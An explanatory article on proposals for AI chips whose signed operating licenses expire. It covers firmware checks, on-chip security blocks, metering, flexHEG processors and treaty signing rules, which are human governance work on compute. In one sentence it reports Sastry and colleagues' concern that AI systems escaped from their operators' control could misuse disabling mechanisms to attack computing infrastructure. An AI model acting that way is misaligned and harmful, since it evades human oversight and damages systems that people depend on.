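# AI chips whose operating licenses lapse when a state leaves a treaty

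## What are AI chips with expiring licenses, and how would they enforce a treaty?

An AI chip with an expiring license is a processor that works at full capacity only while it holds a current, digitally signed permission to run. Under a treaty, the members would issue licenses for the AI chips in each member state's data centers. Each license would cover a set time or a set amount of work, and the members would renew it for as long as the state stayed in the treaty. If the state withdrew, the members would stop renewing its licenses, and its chips would slow down or halt once the last ones ran out, without anyone having to enter the country, seize equipment or send a command.

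As of December 2026, enforcing a treaty through expiring chip licenses is only a proposal. No treaty provides for it, and no AI chip in service depends on renewable licenses of this kind. The most similar commercial system is Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licenses that unlock certain functions of a processor they already own. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a precedent.

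The word "license" also has an older meaning in chip policy, a legal permit to export a shipment. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule, due to take effect 90 days later, that requires export licenses for advanced AI chips bound for overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Wright (2026) explained in *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* that the rule was meant to stop Chinese firms from reaching restricted Nvidia chips through data centers in third countries. Once an exported chip arrives, it runs whether or not the export license still stands, but an operating license is a message that the chip itself checks and depends on to function.

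### Chips and signatures

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Training a leading model means spreading one calculation across many chips at once, typically more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, according to O'Gara and colleagues. They also note that the computation used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the preceding decade. Finished models run on accelerators too, so a state whose licenses lapsed would lose capacity to use AI as well as to develop it.

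Regulators focus on chips because the other ingredients of AI are so hard to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can copy and share data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, while a chip is a physical object that its maker can withhold. Very few firms can make the best chips. Nvidia dominates design, TSMC in Taiwan dominates manufacture, and the Dutch company ASML supplies essential machinery. For that reason, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that putting governance mechanisms into every cutting-edge AI chip would require only a small number of countries to agree.

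The license relies on digital signatures. The issuer, the body or group of states that grants licenses, generates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature for a particular message. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches both the message and the public key, but cannot practically use it to produce a new signature. If someone changes even one digit of the message, the check fails.

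A license needs to contain very little information. The example in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) names one chip, includes an identification number so that the owner cannot use the license twice, and permits 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use these up in about a week.

The chip needs only the public key to check a license. An owner who cuts the chip open and reads that key can't use it to forge one. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives this as an advantage of building the scheme on public-key cryptography. Whoever holds the private key controls the chips, and that could be one agency or several states that must sign together. Anyone who stole the private key could issue unlimited licenses.

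### Why the chip stops by default

The licenses need renewing because a remote "off" command fails against an owner who wants to keep computing. The owner controls the building and the cables, and can disconnect the chips from the internet, shield them against radio signals or move them somewhere unknown. Petrie writes in the 2025 paper that there is "not a reliable way to send an 'off' signal" to such chips. The design therefore follows the dead man's switch, the train control that applies the brakes when the driver lets go. The chip stops unless permission keeps arriving.

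Expiring licenses turn the owner's control over communications to the issuer's advantage, because a state that blocks incoming messages also blocks its own renewals. If a state leaves the treaty, the remaining members only have to stop signing its renewals.

A chip does not have to be online to receive a license, which is why the approach is called "offline licensing". For chips with no connection to outside networks, Petrie's 2024 design lets the owner collect the chips' identification numbers and send them to the regulator, by email if necessary. The owner then brings the signed licenses back to the chips. Military and other sensitive data centers could in principle take part this way, though they would still have to disclose which chips they held.

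The drawback is that a severed cable, a cyberattack on the issuer or the destruction of its keys would also stop the chips of members that are still in the treaty. Petrie (2025) recommends keeping backup copies of the keys in several places, delivering licenses by satellite or by hand in an emergency, and making licenses last long enough, perhaps days, for engineers to restore a broken link. However, longer licenses also give a state that leaves the treaty more time to keep using its chips.

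Sastry and colleagues raise a more serious worry, that malicious actors or AI systems that have escaped their operators' control might use a disabling mechanism to attack the computing infrastructure that depends on it. They would reserve remote enforcement for cases where the expected harm from AI is extremely high, and are not sure it is desirable even then. The damage would depend partly on how much an expired license restricts a chip. Several of the proposals allow for reduced performance instead of a complete shutdown.

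### Verifying conduct and preventing misconduct

Arms control usually relies on verification. Inspectors, satellites and official declarations show whether each party is keeping its promises, and the other parties decide how to respond to a breach. CNAS applies the same idea to chips, where verification means that a chip's user proves a claim about its use, such as how much computation went into a training run. Operating licenses are a means of enforcement for cases where an owner acquired the chip illegally or a user refuses a legally required verification.

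*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) distinguishes verification, which gives assurance about what has happened so far, from enforcement, which extends that assurance to what can happen next. In an agreement that relies only on verification, states comply because they expect the others to retaliate against a violation, most likely by abandoning the limits too.

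Retaliation works only if someone is still able to retaliate. This is the main argument for building prevention into hardware, and the developers of flexHEG make it most directly. FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is a proposed secure processor and enclosure that would verify or enforce agreed rules on an AI chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that a single violation involving very powerful AI might do irreversible harm or leave the violator too strong to punish. A short memo from the same project, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), adds that governments that cannot rule out cheating will keep worrying about who releases stronger systems first. The argument depends on how dangerous AI becomes. For lesser harms, detecting violations and then penalizing them may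 be enough.

An operating license controls whether a chip runs, but not what it computes. Petrie's 2024 design counts clock cycles because it is meant only to enable or disable chips. The issuer could not use such a license to tell a forbidden training run from a weather forecast, so it would have to detect cheating by other means before it could punish it.

A state announces its withdrawal from a treaty, so no one has to detect it, but letting its chip licenses lapse in response raises a legal difficulty. International law treats leaving a treaty as an ordinary act, and many arms control agreements contain a clause that allows it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, six months after giving notice.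 A state that follows such a clause acts lawfully, yet expiring licenses would impose a heavy material loss on it. In export control, by contrast, the loss is meant to fall on a smuggler or on a buyer who violated the terms of sale.

### From export control to treaties

Most of the early work was meant to counter smuggling or did not concern foreign states at all. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, described an early version in an undated post, *Crypto-fed Computation*. Chips would need "a steady stream of cryptographic keys", and without it they would drop to a small fraction of their capacity or to none. Aguirre wanted to monitor large computations, make them depend on an outside regulator's continuing consent, and be able to shut off an AI system that had slipped out of control. A government agency or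 just a laboratory's own security team could supply the keys. The post does not discuss treaties, but Aguirre concedes a weakness that any treaty would inherit, which is that people who dislike the lock can use hardware without one.

The idea gained technical detail in early 2024, when Washington was looking for ways to enforce the chip export restrictions it had introduced in October 2022. The CNAS report, published on January 8, identified export control as the promising near-term use. It treated international agreements as a later use, mainly because chips could help to verify them. It described license keys from "the manufacturer (or a regulator)". Knight (2024), in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, a *Wired* article from the same month, reported a wider version in which an international regulator might issue the licenses and cut off access by refusing to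 issue new ones.

A 2024 RAND report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues also proposed offline licensing. Its subtitle gives the purpose as "Developing Technical Solutions to Exempt Items Otherwise Classified Under Export Control". Petrie's design followed in April and was also meant to support the American export controls. Petrie noted that if dangerous capabilities came to light, regulators could halt the use of chips "simply by not re-issuing new licenses".

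In a paper dated February 14, 2024, Sastry and colleagues described the two parts of such a treaty mechanism separately. Their example of an expiring license is an export control, in which a regulator renews the authorization and the chip's producer administers it. They also discuss multiparty control, under which a risky training run could start only after several parties had signed for it. They call this idea speculative and compare it to the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorized person. A treaty of the kind described here would combine the two by having several states control the renewal of expiring licenses.

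The flexHEG project aimed at international agreements from the start. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) credits the original concept to David "davidad" Dalrymple, who worked at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The August 2024 memo lists several rules that the hardware could apply, including one that requires an unexpired license for computations of a certain size. In the longer report of that month, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe a chip that stops working unless it receives a software update at regular intervals, such as every three months. A quorum of authorized parties must sign each update. They also mention a proof of concept, made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, that was not intended to meet the full security requirements.

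Both lines of work continued in 2025. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends periodic authorization of chips as a supplement to export controls, and claims only that fewer smuggled chips would work. Aarne and Petrie described the clearest treaty use in April. They consider giving each bloc of states the ability to disable much of the others' AI computing through operating licenses. They do not expect the blocs to use this veto regularly, and see its value in the leverage it would give states that were falling behind. Aguirre also moved toward treaties in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, a long essay that builds on the CNAS and RAND reports. The chapter calls for an agreement led by the United States and China to cap the computation that goes into AI. One of the tools it lists is a license for a limited amount of training or use, which the authority could withhold.

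*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, September 2, 2025), written partly by a member of the campaign group PauseAI, contains the most explicit proposal for a treaty body to issue the licenses. A national regulator or a treaty body would set quotas of computation and issue the licenses, and could refuse to renew them to pause AI development. In a paper from the same month, Petrie leaves open who would issue the licenses, but mentions countries in an international agreement as one possibility.

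Under a treaty, the locks on chips would have to hold against a state rather than a smuggler. A smuggler has some diverted chips and a reason to stay hidden, while a state that has openly left a treaty has every chip on its territory, its own engineers and nothing to conceal. The 2024 export-control designs do not show that a lock would hold against such a state. The treaty proposals have mostly concerned triggers other than withdrawal. Al Ramiah and colleagues would refuse renewal when a chip moves to a prohibited jurisdiction, when it has links to a disallowed actor, or when new export controls cover it, but their examples do not include a member's withdrawal. Aarne and Petrie present their veto as a bargaining tool between rival blocs. Licenses that lapse because a state has left would extend both proposals.

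## How does a chip check a license and stop when it runs out?

A licensing system needs a license, a meter that tracks how much of it the chip has used, and what O'Gara and colleagues call a throttling action, which restricts the chip when the license runs out. Engineers could put these parts in the chip's existing firmware, in thousands of small circuits spread across the chip, or in a separate processor beside it. The choice affects how soon a treaty could use the system and whether a license could permit only some kinds of work.

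### A license check in firmware

Petrie's 2024 design runs entirely in firmware, the low-level code that operates a chip's components. A manufacturer can update firmware after selling the chip, and Petrie kept the design as simple as possible so that even chips already in data centers could receive it quickly.

The sequence starts with secure boot, a common safeguard that checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware each time the chip powers on. If the signature is missing or wrong, the chip does not start. Without secure boot, an owner could load firmware with no license check. Secure boot also protects the issuer's public key, which is part of the firmware file. An owner who swapped in a different key to sign their own licenses would invalidate the manufacturer's signature.

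The chip then searches its memory for a license and accepts one only if it passes four checks, one for each of its three fields and one for the signature:

- The chip identity in the license matches the chip's own.
- The license number is higher than any the chip has already used.
- The number of cycles is reasonable (a negative number would fail).
- The signature matches both the license's contents and the issuer's public key.

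If no license passes, the chip sends an error message requesting one and does no computing until a valid license arrives. If a license passes, the chip records the license's number in secure memory, adds the permitted cycles to the usage allowance, and runs normally. Each clock cycle lowers the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and searches for another license. Petrie suggests letting the chip hold several licenses at once so that authorized work can continue without a break, although an owner could then stockpile them.

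Petrie's example license of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles lasts about 6.8 days on a chip running continuously at 1.7 billion cycles a second, so the chip would need about 54 licenses a year. An issuer responsible for a million such chips would have to sign fewer than two licenses a second on average.

A lapsed license could also limit a chip without stopping it completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 hardware mechanisms, reports that RAND's 2024 version of the scheme would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. O'Gara and colleagues note that a chip could instead restrict only one function, such as memory transfers.

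### Why the chip needs memory that its owner cannot rewrite

Secure boot alone accepts any firmware the manufacturer has ever signed, so an owner could reinstall a version from before licensing and run the chip without a license. Rollback protection prevents this by storing on the chip the lowest firmware version it will accept. That number can only increase, and installing the licensing firmware raises it. Every later security fix has to raise it again, or owners could go back to the flawed version. The issuer can ask for proof of the chip's state through attestation, in which the chip reports its state and signs the report with a private key unique to that chip.

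License numbers need the same kind of protection. If the chip kept its record of used licenses in ordinary flash memory, the owner could copy the memory, use up a license and restore the copy, and the chip would treat the license as new. Signing the record would not help, because the restored copy would also have a valid signature. Petrie therefore suggests recording licenses in eFuses, microscopic fuses that a chip can burn but not repair.

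A chip may have only tens or hundreds of eFuses to spare. If each license burned one, 100 fuses would last less than two years with the weekly licenses in the example. Larger licenses would make the fuses last longer, but would also let a state that left the treaty keep its chips running for longer.

A chip without protected memory could generate a random number, called a nonce, at startup and accept only a license that contains it. The chip would reject old licenses because they would contain different numbers. The owner would have to contact the issuer for a new license every time the chip starts.

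The firmware design also loses the rest of the current license when the chip powers off, because it has nowhere safe to store the running count. O'Gara and colleagues explain that flash memory is too slow to record every change in a fast-moving count, and that frequent writing wears it out. They suggest saving the count periodically, such as once an hour, and adding a capacitor that stores enough electricity for a final save if the power fails.

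Even with the right memory, the design depends on two private keys, the issuer's for signing licenses and the manufacturer's for signing firmware. Petrie proposes that several regulators sign each license, which would protect against the theft of one regulator's key. Multiple signatures would not stop a manufacturer, or a government with power over it, from signing firmware that skips the license check. Treaty members would therefore need some control over firmware as well as licenses.

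### Thousands of locks on one chip

A firmware check is a single point of failure. Petrie's 2025 design repeats the check in thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, placed among the chip's ordinary circuits. Each block has its own nonce, license and usage allowance, and performs one small operation that the chip needs to work.

When the chip powers on, the allowance in every block is zero. Each block generates a 128-bit nonce from a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates with tiny, unpredictable variations in timing. Other circuits collect the nonces from all the blocks, and the chip's owner forwards them to the issuer. The issuer signs a license for each nonce and sends the licenses back. Each block checks the signature on its license against a public key that the manufacturer wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds the permitted amount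 to its allowance, which falls by one each time the block performs its operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing it.

The operation can be very simple. In Petrie's smallest example, a switch reads the first bit of a data packet's address and sends the packet left for a 0 and right for a 1. Other blocks might do addition. If some of these operations fail, the chip's results will be wrong. An owner would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they perform. This requirement is meant to make physical attacks impractical on a large scale.

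Because the main version starts from zero at power-on, it needs no permanent record of used licenses and so avoids the shortage of eFuses. It also needs new licenses after every restart. If a departing state switched off its chips for maintenance after renewals had stopped, they would not run again.

Random nonces protect against reuse only if they practically never repeat. Petrie estimates how many licenses a large system would issue by multiplying 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips, two licenses per block per day, and five years of 365 days. The footnote gives the total as 36 trillion, but these factors multiply to 3.65 trillion. The printed total would fit 10,000 blocks per chip, the number Petrie uses to estimate the area. There are 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, possible nonces, so the chance that a new one matches any earlier license is about 1 in 10<sup>26</sup>,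 lower than the published 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. The chance of any repeat among all 3.65 trillion nonces is only about 2 in 100 trillion, provided that the generators are truly random.

The blocks would take up little of the chip. Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures, and engineers have built compact versions with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or fewer than 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari considers the budget tight, since circuits that resist electrical attacks and do not leak information need extra transistors. Even if each block were five times as large, 10,000 of them would use only 2.5% of the chip's transistors.

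Integrating the blocks into a chip's design is harder than finding room for them. Designers would have to place them where a small delay does no harm and confirm that no useful path through the chip bypasses them. A faulty block could also stop a chip with a valid license. Petrie expects the work to require substantial help from the leading chip designers.

The issuer would have more work too. With 1,000 blocks per chip, issuing two licenses a day for a million chips would take two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. If several states had to sign every license, each would have to sign at that rate. The nonces from one chip would total roughly 10 kilobytes. Petrie warns that operators of isolated data centers may worry that these outgoing messages could carry secrets.

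Petrie would also include blocks that rely on different methods, in case one method fails. One version replaces the random number with the block's identity and a permanent license counter. Another uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits that the issuer also knows, and each nonce selects 50 of them for the license to reveal. After about 100 licenses, an attacker might know half of the bits and would have to guess the other 25 or so in a new license. With a one-second delay between guesses, trying every combination would take about a year. Unlike a public-key design, this version requires the issuer to store a secret for every block, and anyone who stole the list could produce licenses.

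### A separate processor that can recognize kinds of work

The firmware and security-block designs license a set amount of computing for any purpose. The flexHEG guarantee processor, a small general-purpose computer that monitors the AI chip from inside a protective enclosure, could also restrict what the chip computes. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) say the processor needs, among other things, a reliable real-time clock, a secure source of random numbers, and protection against unauthorized firmware. They cite a related device, the Intel Management Engine, which is a separate processor in many Intel products that handles functions such as theft prevention and licensing.

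In this design, the guarantee processor blocks the AI chip if it has run too long without a new license, as measured by the clock or a cycle counter. Each license also specifies the oldest firmware version the processor may use, so an owner who ignores an update loses use of the chip just as if the license had expired. Treaty members could use this requirement to change the rules for every chip, but only as quickly as licenses come up for renewal.

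*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes licenses for general use and licenses for particular activities, such as very large training runs. A chip without a license could still operate under baseline rules. These might allow any work on a small, isolated cluster of chips, or specific jobs that the authorities had signed as safe, such as running a particular finished model with its safeguards in place. Most chips that only run finished models might then need no license. A state that left such a treaty would lose the ability to train large new models, but many of its existing AI services could continue.

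A serious drawback of baseline rules is that the issuer cannot force owners to install a correction, because the rules protect owners only if the issuer cannot withdraw them. If someone found a way to train a forbidden model under the baseline rules, the loophole would stay open on every chip whose owner declined the fix. Petrie and Aarne add that the baseline allowance is hard to set, since a generous one would weaken enforcement and a very small one would be almost the same as none.

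A large training run is hard to recognize because each chip, viewed alone, appears to be doing standard matrix multiplications. Petrie and Aarne propose that guarantee processors keep a shared record of how much computation contributed to each result. Whenever a chip sends data to another, its guarantee processor attaches a log of every chip that contributed and how many operations each had performed. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own log and keeps the higher count for chips already listed.

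The log has to list each chip's operations separately to avoid counting work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips passed along only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips had performed only 3,000. With separate entries, A's 2,000 operations are already listed under A, so they aren't added again. A log covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that chips exchange during training.

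A developer might try to hide earlier work by saving a partly trained model and loading it again as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring an auditor to approve outside data or imposing a delay before the chips can use new data. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer trying to reach 10<sup>27</sup> would need ten runs in sequence and more than two years of waiting.

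All of this requires much more capable hardware than counting cycles does. The guarantee processor has to see the data entering and leaving the chip. Petrie and Aarne think the network interface controller, which connects a chip to the rest of the cluster, is the most promising place for other companies to add one. They would like the guarantee processor to be powerful enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. Ansari notes that an enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks but makes the guarantee processor a single point of failure. No one has published an estimate of how much performance a chip would lose if all its data had to pass through a guarantee processor.

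### Measuring use by cycles, operations or dates

An issuer could limit a license by clock cycles, by operations or by calendar time.

| Meter | What uses up the license | What the chip needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | Time the chip spends running | A secure cycle counter | The count does not reflect how much work the chip does |
| Operations | Calculations the chip performs | Secure counters for each type of arithmetic | An owner may shift work to a type that no counter covers |
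| Calendar time | The passing of days | A secure clock that runs even when the chip is off | An owner may try to slow or stop the clock |

Petrie chose cycles for the firmware design because every AI chip can count them and they closely track running time, but they measure work only loosely. Petrie and Aarne put the H100's top speed at nearly 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> simple integer operations a second, so the example license would permit up to about 10<sup>21</sup> operations. A chip that spent half its time waiting for data would use up the same license after doing half as many.

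Counting operations directly measures how much computation a chip does. It would suit a treaty that capped each member's computation, and it would not penalize a member for idle chips. But AI chips have separate circuits for different types of arithmetic, and a license that limited only one type would leave the others unlimited. O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities that a chip could meter, including energy, memory transfers and the data it exchanges with other chips. Comparing several meters would make it harder to falsify any one of them. Current chips have performance counters for many of these quantities, but users can reset them, so a license would need new counters that users cannot reset.

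For a treaty meant to cut off a state that leaves, limiting licenses by calendar time is clearly better than metering cycles or operations, because withdrawal periods are set in days and months. With a cycle or operation meter, an owner can switch a chip off, save the unused licenses and use them much later. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring reports of use to discourage this. A chip with a real-time clock could reject any license after a fixed date, so the remaining members would know when the last one would expire.

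The clock is also the hardest of these meters to build. It has to run through shipping and power cuts, so it needs a battery inside the protected area. It must also stay accurate as temperatures change and resist owners who tamper with its power supply. O'Gara and colleagues treat securing such a clock as a research topic. An issuer could combine a fixed expiry date with a cycle limit, so that an owner who stopped the clock would still run out of cycles.

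### What exists in late 2026

Commercial AI chips already have several of the necessary parts. Nvidia's product brief for a version of the H100 describes secure boot, rollback protection and a way to revoke keys, and Petrie inferred from it that the chip had the most important features for firmware licensing. The brief does not make clear how much protected memory is left for recording licenses. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processors on each of its AI chips for management and security, and some of these might be able to run the license check.

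Newer chips go further, mainly because cloud customers want to keep their data private. Nvidia's confidential computing mode encrypts a customer's work so that the data center's operator cannot read it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that on the H100 this mode left the chip's memory and the direct links between chips unprotected. The next generation encrypts both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), published in August, describes a system in which the chip releases its encryption keys only after a remote party has verified the chip and its software. The technology now supports work spread across several chips, so the 2025 flexHEG reports' statement that it did not, which Ansari repeated in April 2026, is out of date.

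Confidential computing resembles licensing in that a cryptographic check must succeed before the protected work can begin. But an owner can leave confidential computing off and use the chip as usual, so a treaty would still need firmware or hardware that blocks ordinary work without a license.

The closest thing to a working license gate is a small research device that El-Hadedy described in November in *WADJET* (2026). El-Hadedy built it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. A separate authority approves each job by encrypting it together with a sequence number. The gate holds the entire job and starts the accelerator only after verifying the job and checking that its sequence number is higher than the last. In a test with a language model, the gate passed all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 that had been altered or resent. The check added about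 ten microseconds to each job, or about two thousandths of a second for one pass of the test model, which takes 210 jobs.

The device shows that a hardware gate can check approvals and reject old ones without slowing the accelerator much, but it was not designed for a hostile owner. El-Hadedy excludes physical attacks and assumes that untrusted software cannot reset the gate, because a reset erases the gate's key and its record of past jobs. A state with its own data centers could reset its chips at any time. The gate also approves jobs one at a time, whereas an operating license covers a period of time or an amount of work.

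Ansari's review, dated April 7, 2026, rates hardware off-switches, secure on-chip metering, flexHEG and hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Attestation based on existing commercial features gets the better rating of "near-term", meaning that it needs engineering but no fundamental research. The review rates remote disablement as technically in need of research and politically speculative. The ratings come from published literature, so they would not reflect unpublished work by chip companies or governments. El-Hadedy's gate appeared later, but it is too different from a licensed AI chip to change these ratings.

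The best-known time estimates are more than two years old. In April 2024, Petrie guessed that a firmware proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six months, and that in the best case chips could have the system within a year. Petrie thought the task was probably simpler than building Nvidia's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, which had to distinguish mining from other work. For a hardware version, Petrie used the January 2024 CNAS report's estimate of two to four years.

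Petrie's one-year estimate for firmware ran out in the spring of 2025, and no such chip is in service yet. Owners cannot install licensing firmware unless the manufacturer signs it, so the estimate depended on a manufacturer choosing to do the work, and the missed date does not show that the engineering was harder than Petrie thought. The estimate for hardware, counted from early 2024, runs from early 2026 to early 2028, but it also assumed that leading chip companies would take part.

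Later estimates also count the time new chips take to replace old ones. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne estimated that adding flexHEG hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that those chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace older ones in advanced AI development. If manufacturers began in December 2026, the process would finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. Firmware updates or add-on components would be less secure but might take only two to four years if they proved easy to integrate. Ansari cites a CNAS estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the chips to spread widely. With the same starting date, that process would finish between 2032 and 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the biggest planned data centers. As O'Gara and colleagues point out,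 the number of chips without any such mechanism keeps growing in the meantime.

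## Who signs the licenses, and whose chips stop when one state leaves?

An AI chip can check only whether a license carries enough valid signatures from the keys on the chip's list. It has no way to check which states belong to the treaty. The signing rule sets whose keys count and how many must sign, so it determines whether a withdrawal stops the departing state's chips, everyone's chips or none.

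Most of the technical work doesn't specify who must sign a license. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found offline licensing in three of them and kill-switches in four. The comparison covers technical feasibility but not institutions or sovereignty. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* briefly lists the main options: a license could need a signature from any one of a set of governments, from a majority of them, or from all of them. The effects of each option on a state that leaves are inferred from these designs, and nobody has tested them.

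Petrie and Aarne give a short program for approving firmware updates, and it would work equally well for licenses. The chip holds a list of *n* authorized signers and their public keys. It counts at most one valid signature from each listed signer, ignores all others, and accepts the file once it has counted *k*. This means that *n* − *k* + 1 signers can stop a chip by refusing to sign its license.

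### Three blocs, two blocs and a single issuer

Suppose blocs A, B and C each hold one key, and each bloc signs for its own chips. A leaves the treaty, and the remaining members refuse to sign for A's chips. The table shows the result under different rules, including rules for a treaty with only two blocs.

| Members | Signatures a license needs | A's chips after A leaves | Other members' chips | Who could disable A while it is still a member |
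|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | All three | Stop | Stop if A refuses to sign | B or C alone |
| A, B, C | Any one | Keep running | Keep running | No one |
| A, B, C | Any two | Stop | Keep running | B and C together |
| A, B | Both | Stop | Stop if A refuses to sign | B |
| A, B | Either one | Keep running | Keep running | No one |
| A, B | The other bloc's (cross-signing) | Stop | Stop if A refuses to sign | B |
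| A, B, C | B's only | Stop | Keep running if B agrees | B |
| A, B, C | A's only | Keep running | Stop if A refuses to sign | No one |

If A, B and C must all sign each license, A can threaten to halt every AI chip under the treaty by leaving. B and C could stop A's chips by refusing to sign, but A would then do the same to them. Any member could also halt the chips without leaving, by withholding its signature. If one signature is enough, A can license its own chips and keep running them after it leaves.

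Only the two-of-three rule stops A's chips when A leaves and keeps B's and C's running, because A has one signature and needs another, while B and C have two between them. But B and C could also use the rule to disable A's chips during an ordinary quarrel, such as one over trade, while A is keeping every promise it made. And if either B or C sympathized with A, or sold it a signature, A's chips would keep running after it left.

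Treaties with more members have more thresholds to choose from. When each member holds one key, a lapse can be limited to the departing state if *k* is at least 2 and at most *n* − 1. Under a three-of-five rule, a departing state would need two other states to sign to keep its chips running, and three members would have to refuse to sign to disable another member's chips. Raising the threshold to four would force the departing state to find three other signers, but any two members could then disable another's chips. Lowering it to two would protect members well, because all four of the others would have to refuse, but a departing state would need only one other signer.

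A second departure could restart the chips that the first one stopped. Suppose A has left under the two-of-three rule and its chips have stopped. If B leaves too, A and B hold two valid keys and can license each other. A's chips then start again and C's stop, even though C is the only bloc still in the treaty. Members could try to prevent this by removing A's key from the list, since Petrie and Aarne allow an update to change who approves later ones. B and C could install that update on their own chips, but A would have no reason to install it. If the public keys were hardwired, as in Petrie's security blocks, nobody could change the list at all.

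With two blocs, a license can require either one signature or two, and neither threshold stops only the chips of the side that leaves. Cross-signing, in which each bloc licenses the other's chips, has almost the same effect as requiring both signatures, because each bloc would always sign for its own chips. If one side leaves, each can disable the other's chips. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) described an early version of this exchange, in which an Alpha Institute and a Beta Institute each give the other control over their own use of a technology.

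One weakness of cross-signing is that A holds the key that licenses B's chips, so A could run any of them that reached it through theft or smuggling. Both blocs would also have to trust the circuit that checks the licenses. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could design the protective enclosures for each other's chips, but they advise against doing this with the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw in its license mechanism might let the bloc that designed it restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. They propose instead fitting two processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. They imagine this raising the overhead from perhaps 5% to 10%. The second processor would block a secret loophole in the first, but either bloc's processor could still halt the chip by giving a different output.

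A single national issuer is the simplest arrangement and the least equal. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the compute provider periodically authorizes the chips. That suits export control, where the supplier wants power over the buyer and accepts no limit in return. Under a treaty, the issuing state could leave, keep its own chips running and stop everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie also mention licenses from the government of the place where a chip is meant to operate. These would help a government control its own companies, but it could keep signing them after leaving the treaty.

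### A secretariat as issuer

Giving the only signing key to an international secretariat appears to solve the problem. No member could license itself or block another's license. If A left, the secretariat would stop signing licenses for A and keep signing them for everyone else. Al Ramiah and colleagues allow for a treaty body in this role. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a broader power, under which chips would run only models that an international authority had approved, and estimates that it would take two to six years to develop.

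However, the secretariat would need the kind of trust that flexHEG was meant to make unnecessary. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* assumes that it is "extremely difficult" to find or create a third party that all major powers would trust to enforce rules. The international body that Aarne and Petrie describe would only set a standard for the hardware, oversee production, and keep registers of chip factories, chips and data centers. States would keep the power to sign.

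This account of how someone might capture an issuing secretariat is again inference. The host state has the most direct means, because it controls the police, the power supply and the network cables, and the staff live on its territory. If it cut the power, all signing would stop, and every member's chips, including its own, would halt as their licenses ran out. A host that planned to leave the treaty would gain more by forcing the staff to keep signing for it. The secretariat could keep its key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs messages without revealing the key. That would make the key hard to copy, but the module would still sign for whoever controlled the people authorized to operate it.

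Other states would have influence too. A large contributor could withhold money, and the country that built the signing equipment might have built in a backdoor. The secretariat could reduce these risks by opening offices in three blocs and requiring two of them to sign each license. But a host government could coerce its local office, so this would be close to requiring approval from two of the three host governments. An office would add some protection if its staff resisted, or if the other offices noticed the pressure and stopped accepting the coerced office's signatures.

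### Rule changes that need everyone's signature

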